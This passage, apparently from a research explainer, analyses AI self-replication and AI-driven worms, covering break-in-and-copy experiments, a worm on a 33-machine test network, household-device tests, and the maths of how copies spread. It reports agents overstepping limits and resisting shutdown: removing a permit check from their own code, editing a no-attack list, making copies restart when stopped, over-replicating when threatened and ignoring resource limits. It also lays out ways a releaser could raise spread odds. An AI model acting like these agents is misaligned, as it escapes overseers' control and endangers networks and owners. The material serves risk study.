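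Other agents escaped but didn't detect that they had finished. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a stable new deployment, detected that the old one was still shrinking, and created another that it didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the most surplus instances, 90, but escaped in only 20 percent of runs. The Morris worm also made too many copies of itself, which made it obvious.

Copying was easier in this test than in real replication because the agents already had permission to create instances and Kubernetes did the installing, so an agent could make a copy with a single command. The results are therefore better evidence about judgement than about technical skill. The models tested were also old for a report dated February 2026. They came out between 2024 and mid-2025, although the report used newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, to study other risks.

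The same laboratory had studied over-copying in more detail a few months earlier, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the success rates in earlier studies were a poor guide to risk, because those studies had told agents to replicate and then counted how many did. In one of its tests, an agent had to keep a service fast as demand rose, which it could do by starting more instances of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in all ten runs. Claude started 20 instances in total and never exceeded the number it needed, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded the number it needed in every run.

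However, Claude Sonnet 4's restraint depended on the situation. In the other test, where an automatic process threatened its service, it made too many instances in 90 percent of runs. An agent that replicates cautiously when nothing threatens it may not do so once someone tries to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use more of the cluster's resources, although this conflicted with keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely, and OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in 20 percent of runs, down from 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every run, and Qwen3-32B in 90 percent of runs. A releaser who relied on written instructions to limit an agent's spread would have to check beforehand whether its model followed them.

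Success rates under direct instruction are still the better guide to what a releaser could achieve. But making too many copies would affect how long a released agent lasted, since the extra copies use up money and make the agent easier to notice.

### From separate steps to a whole chain

An agent that can do each step in a separate test may still be unable to do them all in a row. Suppose that making a new copy takes ten steps, that the agent succeeds at each one 90 percent of the time, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the whole chain is

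0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that looks reliable on every separate test would fail to make a complete copy of itself almost two times out of three. The chance of three complete copies in a row, each made by the one before, would be about 4 percent.

The calculation assumes that the agent gets one try at each step, which is often too pessimistic. If the agent could notice each failure and try once more with the same chance of success, it would complete each step 99 percent of the time and the whole chain about 90 percent of the time. In the Fudan experiments, a successful copy sometimes took more than 30 actions. If the agent had only one try at each action, with a 90 percent chance of success, about one attempt in 24 would have worked. Qwen2.5-72B made many mistakes but fixed them, and it succeeded in nine out of ten attempts in the 2024 study.

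The calculation can also be too optimistic. Failures are not always independent, and a model that fails a step because it lacks the necessary skill will probably fail again however often it retries. If it has no chance of passing or avoiding an identity check, it cannot complete the chain, however well it does the other steps. Separate tests also begin from a clean setup prepared by researchers. In a real chain, the agent begins each step with whatever its earlier steps left behind, so it may have to work with a badly configured server or without a password it failed to save.

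This is why AISI drew only a limited conclusion from RepliBench. If AISI broke self-replication down correctly, a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate on its own, so a low score is fairly good evidence that the model is safe in this respect. But a model that can do all of the tasks might still fail to put them together, so a high score is mostly a reason to run a more realistic test.

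A releaser can make replication more likely by doing some of the steps. In the ten-step example, a person who did three of them perfectly would raise the chance of the first copy from 35 to about 48 percent. Doing the steps at which the agent fails most often would help even more. The *RepliBench* paper also warns that replication could soon become possible either through better models or "with human assistance". But later copies have to do all ten steps themselves, unless the releaser has left them something reusable, such as an account with money in it.

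None of these tests ran the whole process, from getting resources to staying online for months. RepliBench covered nearly all of the steps but tested them separately. The Fudan agents carried out several steps together, but they were given a login and a machine at the start. In 2026 Air and colleagues came closer to the whole process by making agents break into a barely defended machine first.

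## Can an agent spread by breaking into other computers?

AI agents have broken into other computers, installed working copies of themselves, and had those copies do the same to further machines, but so far only in experiments on machines that researchers had made easy to enter. Two studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence. The Palisade team tested whether an agent could take over one machine at a time and install a model on it. A group led from the University of Toronto released an AI-driven worm on a private network of 33 machines and left it alone for a week. Nobody was defending the machines in either study, so the results are much weaker evidence about well-run computers than about neglected ones.

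### One machine at a time

Air and colleagues ran most of their tests on a single server with powerful graphics chips (GPUs). One container held the agent and another held the target website, with a private network connecting them. The team built four such websites, each with a different planted weakness that was common and easy to exploit. They told the agent its goal and the target's address, but not what the weakness was. An agent that exploited the weakness could find login details for the machine itself. It then had to copy a model and a harness across, install the supporting software and start the model, with no help after the first instruction.

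The team tracked eight milestones. Four covered breaking in: finding the website, getting the login details, logging in, and confirming full control of the machine. The other four covered copying: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model there, and getting a reply from it. A run succeeded if the copy replied, whether or not it went on to attack anything. The researchers did more than 1,000 runs, varying the wording of the instructions, the weakness and the software setup.

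The table gives the results for the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused, since a releaser could get around most refusals.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
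| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 33% |

The four Qwen models are open-weight, and each copied its own weights. The Claude and GPT models are available only through an API and couldn't copy theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 measures how often it can break into an easy target and set up another developer's model there. The copy is a Qwen agent with Qwen's abilities, so the 81 percent would not apply to the next generation. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to estimate how well open-weight models will do when they catch up.

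For most of the models, breaking in was easier than setting up a working copy afterward. GPT-5 took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights in 20, but it never started the copied model. Opus 4 took control in every run and left a working copy in two. Almost all of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came in the routine work after the break-in, such as moving large files and getting a model server to run. RepliBench had found the same weakness in 2025, when models were worst at installing a working copy and keeping it running. This evidence suggests that the best private model had largely overcome that weakness by early 2026.

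Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lost many runs after it had already broken in. The open-weight agents worked in pairs. The first agent broke in and then started a second one to do the copying, so that neither would run out of room for its notes. The large Qwen model started the second agent after only 15 of its 30 successful break-ins. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so after 27 of 28, which largely explains why it did better overall. Air and colleagues say the later failures usually came from agents running out of room anyway, or from file transfers timing out. Better harness software could probably fix much of this.

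Air and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, matched GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't fair, because the two models used different harnesses, and GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install a much larger model. The samples are also small, so at 95 percent confidence the true success rate for either model could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. The improvement between generations is more convincing, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never made a copy and its successor of the same size succeeded in 13 percent of runs.

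### The second and third machines

Worms are dangerous because their copies can make more copies. To test whether an agent's copies could do this, the team saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, then used that copy to attack a new target with a different weakness. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9 percent). The team repeated this with a third target, and copies succeeded in 6 of 94 runs (6 percent), compared with 19 percent for the original agent.

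The copies took control of the second and third targets in 94 and 96 percent of runs, far more often than the original agent took control of the first. The failures came afterwards, in starting the second agent, moving the weights and getting the new model to reply. Each hop also had a different target, so it is unclear whether the copies were at fault or the installation was harder.

If each generation had only one try, the chance of three successes in a row would be

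0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The snapshots hid this difficulty, because the researchers could run the later stages hundreds of times after a single success at the earlier one.

The run from Canada to India took 2 hours and 41 minutes and had no snapshots. The team rented the four machines from three providers and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. At each hop the agent found a different weakness, installed its weights and harness, passed on the original instruction and launched the copy. The hops averaged about 54 minutes. The team stopped the experiment after the third hop, although the last copy could have continued.

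This run showed that a whole chain can work without human help, but one success doesn't show how often that would happen. If Qwen3.6-27B had the same 33 percent chance at every hop as on the first target, about one chain in 27 would get through three hops on the first try. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the next target always appeared at the same address, which meant the agent didn't have to search for it.

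### How many attempts does a copy need?

A 6 percent success rate sounds low, but a copy that fails can usually try again. Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long modelled malware in the same way. For a self-replicating agent, it is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it stops working or somebody removes it. If a copy makes k independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, then

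reproduction number = k × p

The number of copies tends to grow if each copy makes more than one new copy on average, and to shrink if it makes fewer. At a success rate of 6 percent, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself (1 ÷ 0.06). At 9 percent it needs about 11, at 19 percent about five, and at 33 percent three. But the 6 percent figure is based on only six successes. The true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 13 percent, so a copy might need between 8 and 34 attempts.

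Each successful replication in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take about as long, a copy could make 17 attempts in 9 to 17 hours. At that rate, a copy that survived for a day with a steady supply of similar targets would more than replace itself.

A line of copies can die out even if each copy replaces itself on average, because some copies will be unlucky. If each copy makes 17 attempts, each with a 6 percent chance of success, 35 percent of copies would leave no offspring, and a line started by one agent would have about a 96 percent chance of eventually dying out. With 33 attempts per copy, the reproduction number would be about two, and around 80 percent of lines would survive. A releaser can also start more than one line. In the 17-attempt case, launching 50 agents separately would raise the chance that at least one line survived to about 88 percent. A deliberate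 release could therefore succeed at odds that would make an accidental escape very likely to die out.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, approach the same problem through losses. In their model, a fraction μ of the agents disappears in each round, and each success adds κ new agents on average. When agents work independently, the population grows only if the success rate q is above a critical value:

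q > μ ÷ κ

Suppose each copy makes one attempt per round, each success adds one copy, and 10 percent of copies disappear each round. The agent then spreads only if its success rate is above 10 percent, so the removal rate matters as much as the agent's skill. An agent that succeeds 19 percent of the time would spread, and one that succeeds 6 percent of the time would die out. This agrees with the earlier formula, since a copy with a 10 percent chance of disappearing each round lasts ten rounds on average and so makes ten attempts.

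### A worm on a 33-machine network

In the Palisade tests, an agent faced one target at a time. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that had to find its own targets on a simulated company network, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were known software flaws, including ones that criminals have used in real attacks, and others were human mistakes such as default passwords.

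The worm ran on an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The researchers didn't fine-tune the model and put most of their work into the harness. The harness split each attack into stages, gave the model only the information it needed for the current stage, kept track of what had failed, and made the model drop approaches that weren't working. Earlier evaluations had mostly found models of this size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the harness, much as Pan and colleagues had done for simple copying.

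The design also reduces the need for powerful machines. A copy that lands on a computer with a suitable GPU sets up its own model. A copy on a weaker computer runs only the harness and sends its prompts to a model on a GPU machine that the worm already controls.

The team ran the experiment 15 times. Each run began with one agent on one machine, with no information about the rest of the network, and lasted seven days. On average, the worm

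- correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines;
- took full control of 23.1;
- started a copy of itself on 20.4.

The longest chains reached seven generations, though only in two runs, and the average was 5.1.

Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but the correct figure is 70 percent (23.1 of 33 machines). The 73.8 percent is the share it exploited of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified. Their figure for copies, 61.8 percent of the network, is correct. A setup error made one machine impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs, so the worm's success rate against exploitable machines was slightly higher than these percentages.

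In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark multiplied the success rates for the worm's three stages and got about 37 percent for a complete attack. That calculation uses an average that counts every machine equally, including those the worm took on its first try. The raw counts give a lower rate of 31 percent, or about 306 copies from 996 attempts across the 15 runs. A copy succeeding at that rate needs just over three attempts to produce another, compared with 17 for the Palisade agent at its third target.

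Much of the advantage came from software that people had written in advance. The model kept making errors when it had to install copies by itself, so the researchers gave it purpose-built installation tools. With these, it launched a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken and dealt with most of the problems that came up. A capable releaser could write similar tools with some ordinary programming, so the step that stopped most of the models in the Palisade tests is a poor barrier against such a person.

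The number of copies rose in roughly a straight line, then slowed as only the hardest machines remained. It would have grown exponentially if every copy had made more than one new copy at a steady pace. A shortage of computing power may partly explain the difference. Each run had enough for about ten requests to the model at a time, however many copies were waiting. On a real network, copies on weak machines would have the same problem, because they would send requests to a model without adding computing power to run it.

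The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It needed hundreds of model calls to study and attack each machine. WannaCry, a conventional worm that repeated one ready-made attack, reached more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017.

**New flaws.** A conventional worm stops spreading once people patch the flaws it was built to exploit. To test whether an AI worm could exploit newer ones, Guan and colleagues gave three of the machines flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws while it ran. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent).

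The model didn't discover these flaws, and for two of them it had a document with working instructions. Even so, a worm that can follow newly published instructions doesn't need its author to update it. Many organisations hadn't patched the flaw that WannaCry used, though the patch had been available for months. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, an uncontrolled version could act on new warnings before the patches arrived, and no patch will fix a weak password.

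**Stolen computing power.** Guan and colleagues describe the worm as running on computing power it steals, but the 15 main runs didn't fully test this. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks, so they ran the model on their own shared pool. Copies of the worm sent their requests to the model back through the chain to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. The team claims that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. That claim applies to the full design, but in these runs, switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

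The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs and with the passwords supplied. In 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent), the worm set up a working model and a copy of itself that used the model. Both halves of the process have worked, but nobody has yet shown them working together for a week.

### Keeping the worm contained

Guan and colleagues assumed that the worm would take full control of any machine it reached, so they put the main safeguards outside those machines, in the software that ran the virtual network. A firewall blocked all traffic that the team hadn't specifically allowed. A separate server supplied saved copies of software packages, so that the machines appeared to have internet access. Further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from connecting to the internet. The worm also needed a permit from a checking service to start, so that a researcher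 couldn't launch it elsewhere by accident.

The precaution was sensible, because agents did tamper with the safeguards they could reach. Some edited a list of machines that the worm was not supposed to attack. When a fault in the permit check stopped copies from starting on certain systems, several agents found the check in their own code and removed it. In two runs, agents set their copies, without being asked, to restart automatically if someone stopped them. None of this got past the outer layers, and the worm never left the test network.

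In another run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the test machines. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the team shut the agents down by hand, but they missed one, and it used the same passwords to spread through the network again. The researchers left this run out of the main results, but it shows how hard it can be to remove every copy, even for people who own all the machines and know what they are looking for.

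### Would this work outside a laboratory?

Security experts have raised several objections to these studies. Most are reasons why p or k would be smaller on the real internet.

Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even a medium level of monitoring could make the outcome much less frightening. Air and colleagues accept most of this criticism. Their targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no software watching for intruders. Real websites also rarely store login details for the machine they run on, so an attacker would usually need more steps. They reply that their main contribution is the copying, and that other research is advancing agents' ability to break in. This is a reasonable defence of the study, but its success rates don't measure how often an agent would get into a machine that someone had tried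 to protect.

The complaint about planted flaws applies less to Guan and colleagues, who took theirs from standard lists of weaknesses that attackers really use. But their network was unrealistic in other ways. Every machine could be broken into and could reach every other machine, whereas a real company would have many well-protected machines and would usually divide its network into sections. A worm in a real company's network would spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter. If only one machine in a hundred were suitable, an agent that needed 17 attempts at suitable machines to copy itself once would have to examine about 1,700 machines. Examining a machine may take much less time than attacking it, but each contact gives somebody a chance to notice the agent.

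The attempts wouldn't be independent either. In the Toronto experiments, the worm took one machine on all 15 attempts and another on only one attempt in 54. Trying again helps much less when the target is too hard for the model than when the agent fails through bad luck or a typing error. The average success rate would also fall over time, as the worm ran out of easy machines and owners fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

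The most important gap in both studies is the lack of defenders. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, quotes Dan Lahav, the head of the AI security company Irregular, as warning that AI systems tend to be clumsy and do odd things that can set off alarms. Guan and colleagues' results support this, since their worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and warn that a criminal might add one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the experiment is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

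In the same New York Times report, reprinted in The Star, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said that defending against such a worm would take a perfectly secure system. This seems too strong, because a defender can stop an outbreak by blocking just enough attacks to keep the reproduction number below one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that dividing up networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches would still block the worm's routes. A worm that needs five days to take over half of a defenceless network also gives people more time to do these things than WannaCry did.

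Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* emphasised the size of the models. Copying Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, would fill a one-gigabit connection for at least 16 minutes, and that should look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues reply that organisations with GPU servers routinely move files of this size, so a transfer might not stand out. This is plausible for an AI company or a university laboratory but much less so for a dentist's office, which is unlikely to have a suitable GPU anyway.

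The Toronto design avoids part of the problem because only copies on GPU machines need the weights. The other copies send and receive text, but they send a lot of it, and each depends on a GPU machine staying available.

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, one of the experts quoted in Live Science, described the Palisade agent as "a worm with a planner attached". That is accurate, but not very reassuring, because worms without planners have done billions of dollars of damage. A planner also removes one of their main weaknesses, which is that a worm built around a single flaw can't keep spreading once people fix that flaw.

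Some of the simplifications could understate the danger. The basic formula assumes that each copy works alone, but the Toronto agents shared passwords and divided up targets. Crawley and Tanaka extend their model to agents that work together, whose chance of success rises with the size of the group. A small group may then die out while a larger group of identical agents grows, because only the larger group gains copies faster than it loses them. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If it applies to real agents, tests on a few could miss the danger from a few thousand, and a releaser could have a much better chance of success by launching many at once.

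Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model, not a forecast. It assumes that targets don't run out and that large groups are no easier to catch than small ones. The second assumption is doubtful, since thousands of agents trying the same stolen passwords would probably attract attention sooner than three would.

Models have also improved since these studies. Palisade published its results in May 2026, and the Toronto worm ran on a model from 2025. Newer open-weight models would probably be better at both breaking in and copying. Air and colleagues expect a shortage of GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, and this bottleneck would remain because a better model doesn't create more places to run. Smaller models would loosen that limit. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) cites contained tests by Anthropic that examined steps towards spreading without data-centre hardware.

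## Where could the copies run?

Air and colleagues expect a shortage of GPU servers that an agent can break into, but not every copy needs a GPU server. A text-only agent needs only a computer to run its harness, and almost any computer can. A weight-carrying agent copies its model as well, so each copy can run without an outside model provider but needs hardware with far more memory and computing power. The agent could rent that hardware or hijack it in a data centre or in people's homes.

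| Home | What the agent has to copy | Models it could use | Speed of one copy | Whom the copy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small server calling a hosted model | About 50 kilobytes of text, plus a free harness | The best on the market | Usually tens of tokens a second | The model's provider, the server's provider and whoever pays them |
| Rented cloud GPUs | Weights of roughly ten to several hundred gigabytes | The best open-weight models | Usually tens of tokens a second | The cloud provider and whoever pays it |
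| Hijacked data-centre GPUs | The same | Open-weight models that fit on the machine | Usually tens of tokens a second | An owner who hasn't noticed |
| Hijacked household devices | About 13 gigabytes, divided among 15 devices | Small open-weight models | 0.39 tokens a second in Anthropic's test | The people who own the devices and leave them switched on |

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. The size of the weights depends on how many numbers, or parameters, the model has and how precisely the file stores each one:

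size in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to 8 or 4, which makes the model somewhat less capable. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes at 4 bits. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). A model that large would take up about 2,500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so an agent that had stolen one would struggle to find anywhere to run it.

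### Calling a hosted model

*Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents like the six in the OpenLife experiment. Such an agent consists of a few text files containing its instructions, a description of its character and notes on what it has done. The harness is free software, and the hosted model it uses may be answering millions of other people at the same time. To make a copy, the agent needs a small server, which costs a few dollars a month, and an API key, the password that lets a program use a hosted model and identifies the account to bill. It installs the harness, copies the files, adds the key and starts the program. The files are less than a two-millionth the size of the weights that Palisade's largest Qwen agent had to move.

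This is the only one of the four places where a copy can use the best private models, and the copy needs no GPU of its own. Copies also cost so little that an agent could tolerate losing most of them. In the discussion under *Personality Self-Replicators*, one participant expects r-selection, biologists' term for producing many offspring and investing little in each.

An agent that uses a hosted model depends on the model's provider. Everything the agent thinks about passes through the provider's computers, and a copy stops working if the provider closes its account. A hosted model may also refuse to help, and the releaser can't retrain it as freely as a downloaded one.

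A text-only agent can reduce this dependence but not end it. Its files would work with almost any capable model, though switching models might change its behaviour. Several companies also sell access to the same open-weight models. The agent could also use a stolen API key. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions that hackers already buy these from other criminals. The key's owner would be billed for the agent's usage, so the key would work only until the owner noticed the charges and cancelled it.

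### Data-centre GPUs

A copy that runs its own model on a data-centre GPU doesn't need a model provider, and its releaser can train the model not to refuse requests before launch. The copy is limited to open-weight models, but these are improving quickly. Axios reported in June 2026 that criminals could download GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it on their own machines. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected to have an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. However, the best open-weight models are large, so one copy may need several expensive GPUs working together.

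If the agent rents the GPUs, it depends on a cloud company and a supply of money, but it can choose from many companies in many countries. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that crossing a border was no harder for Palisade's agent than moving between machines in the same region.

Rent could become a bigger obstacle as AI improves. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better models will push up the price of computing power, because the same chip will do more valuable work. Patel suggests that if one GPU could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $28 an hour, while a releaser might pay a dollar or two now. A rogue agent would be bidding against legitimate businesses for the same chips, and could afford them only if it earned as much from them as the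 businesses did.

Copies could avoid paying rent by running on hijacked computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) call data-centre GPUs "a clear, high-value target" for a worm that carries its weights. But owners of expensive chips usually need them for their own work, so they have good reason to investigate when the chips are busy and that work slows down.

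### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, wanted to find out whether a copy could run without a data centre. Cheap household gadgets are plentiful, often insecure and rarely supervised. The researchers' tests, published on 12 October 2026, covered different parts of the problem and used different models, so they don't demonstrate a single working agent.

The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位, reports that each box handled two layers. Each box then passed its result to the next. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

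A model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next, so adding more boxes to the line wouldn't make a single copy generate text faster. This Gemma model was also a favourable choice because it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. A model that used all 26 billion would have been several times slower.

At this speed, a copy would write about 34,000 tokens a day, which a model running at 50 tokens a second would write in 11 minutes. If an agent needed 200 tokens to decide on its next action and write the command, each action would take more than eight minutes, and some systems would close the connection before it finished. Reading the results would take additional time.

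Different devices need different software to run a model, and a conventional worm can handle only the devices its author prepared for. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model, to get another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight. According to 量子位, the nine included a Mac, a small Nvidia board for hobbyists and a machine with a powerful gaming graphics card (the RTX 4090).

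The 9-billion-parameter model often failed at this job, so when one agent got stuck, the researchers had the harness start a fresh one and give it the previous agent's notes, error messages and list of things it had tried. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time. 量子位 reports that later generations succeeded 61 to 84 percent of the time. At best, the average number of attempts per success fell from 2.2 to 1.2, with no change to the model's weights.

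Notes would probably help most on devices similar to ones the agent had already tried, because they could contain a working solution. A worm spreading among hundreds of thousands of nearly identical TV boxes would keep encountering such devices.

The researchers also let the small model ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. 量子位 reports that this didn't help, because the small model didn't understand its problems well enough to ask useful questions. This is some evidence against a compromise in which a copy runs a small model on cheap hardware and consults a hosted model only when it gets stuck.

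For the last test, the researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

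Reaching 39 of a possible 40 machines is impressive, but the machines were alike, so we can learn little from five trials about how the agent would do elsewhere.

### What would two million TV boxes add up to?

Criminals have already hijacked household devices on a huge scale. 量子位 gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet that controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. If every device were as good as the ones in the speed test, the botnet could run

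2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

and their combined output would be

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

量子位 attributes the same number of copies to the researchers but a higher total of 80,000 tokens a second, which it equates to the output of 40 H100s, a widely used data-centre GPU. That total doesn't fit the measured speed, because each group of boxes would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second, about 50 percent more than in the test. The comparison also implies that an H100 produces 2,000 tokens a second, and at that rate 52,000 tokens a second would equal only 26 H100s.

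With either total, the botnet has about as much computing power as a few dozen GPUs. Renting 40 of them at two dollars an hour each would cost $80 an hour. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. One hijacked H100 would provide as much computing power as 50,000 to 77,000 hijacked TV boxes.

The total could be higher if 0.39 tokens a second was the speed for a single request. While one box works on a token, the other 14 are idle, so in principle a group could work on up to 15 requests at once. The botnet might then run two million copies, each as slow as before, with the combined output of about 400 H100s. That would be a lot of computing power for a criminal, though small by the standards of an AI company.

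Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Many routers have too little memory to hold even a fifteenth of the model. The boxes in the test shared a local network, while hijacked ones would mostly be in different homes. If each handover between boxes took 0.05 seconds longer, each token would take about 3.3 seconds to generate instead of 2.6.

A bigger problem is that people turn their TV boxes off. A group of 15 works only when all 15 are running, unless the worm keeps spares. If each box were available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be available

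0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46 percent of the time

量子位 is right that unplugging any one machine would make no difference to the network as a whole, but doing so would stop the copy using that machine until the worm found a replacement. Keeping spare machines would prevent this interruption, though each spare would leave fewer machines for other copies.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. At five days each, that would take about 12 weeks, whereas the WannaCry worm reached twice as many machines within days.

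Even a five-day doubling time would require fairly easy targets. A copy limited to one request at a time would write about 168,000 tokens in five days. To double, it would have to take over 15 more devices. That leaves about 11,000 tokens per device, or 56 actions of 200 tokens each, which might be plenty if the devices were alike and left open, especially once the worm had a reusable script. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls per machine. At that rate, a group of TV boxes would take weeks to double.

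Copying the weights to a new machine would take less time than the model's reasoning. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second could send 13 gigabytes in about an hour and a half. Zhou and Freeman point out that a new copy could instead download the weights from a public site where developers share models, so the worm often wouldn't need to upload them.

Gaming computers would be much more useful than TV boxes, but there are fewer of them, and their owners are more likely to install security updates and to notice when a game starts to stutter. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the compressed Gemma model by itself, and would probably run it at more than 100 tokens a second. One gaming computer with this card could therefore do the work of nearly 4,000 TV boxes.

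The worm could also run only the harness on household devices and send requests to a model on a few hijacked GPUs, as in the Toronto design. A single H100 producing 2,000 tokens a second could serve about 5,000 copies at the speed of the TV boxes. But all of those copies would lose access to the model if somebody switched off that machine.

If the model ran on the household devices themselves, there would be no central machine to shut off, an advantage that Zhou and Freeman emphasise. That might justify a great loss of speed for a releaser who cares mainly about survival, but usually not for one who wants money or quick results. Ordinary botnets already flood websites with traffic and disguise where criminals are connecting from, and they don't need a language model.

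### How much did the tests show?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected on X the day after the study came out that it didn't support its headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the criticism as being that the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines were "deliberately left unauthenticated", so anyone could enter without a password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections.

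Kurtzer is right about the hacking. According to the study, its result is an upper bound on real-world success because the machines were open, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reported that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Kimwolf botnet suggests that a great many household devices are easy to break into, but an agent would still have to find them and often compete for them with smaller, faster malware.

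The complaint about agency matters much less for a deliberate release, because a releaser would also tell the agent to spread and could write the software that launches it.

A bigger problem for the headline is that the worm did not make independent copies of itself, in the sense used here. GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation Android devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the worm from there. On each device it installed Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that almost certainly couldn't have continued the job. If the researchers had switched off the server, the worm would have stopped spreading, leaving eight machines running Llama. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents also installed another developer's model, Qwen, but that model could attack new targets.

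According to 量子位, the researchers split the Gemma model and set up the 15 TV boxes themselves, so the tests also did not show a worm assembling a group of boxes. A real worm would have to divide the model, match the pieces to the available memory, and repair the group whenever a box disappeared. People could write software for much of this in advance, as Guan and colleagues did for installation, so these tasks may delay a worm more than prevent it from running on such boxes.

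The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, according to The Dispute Index. This seems fair, since the researchers tested most of the necessary parts and found that they worked, some barely, but nobody has yet combined them on real household devices.

### The forecast for small models

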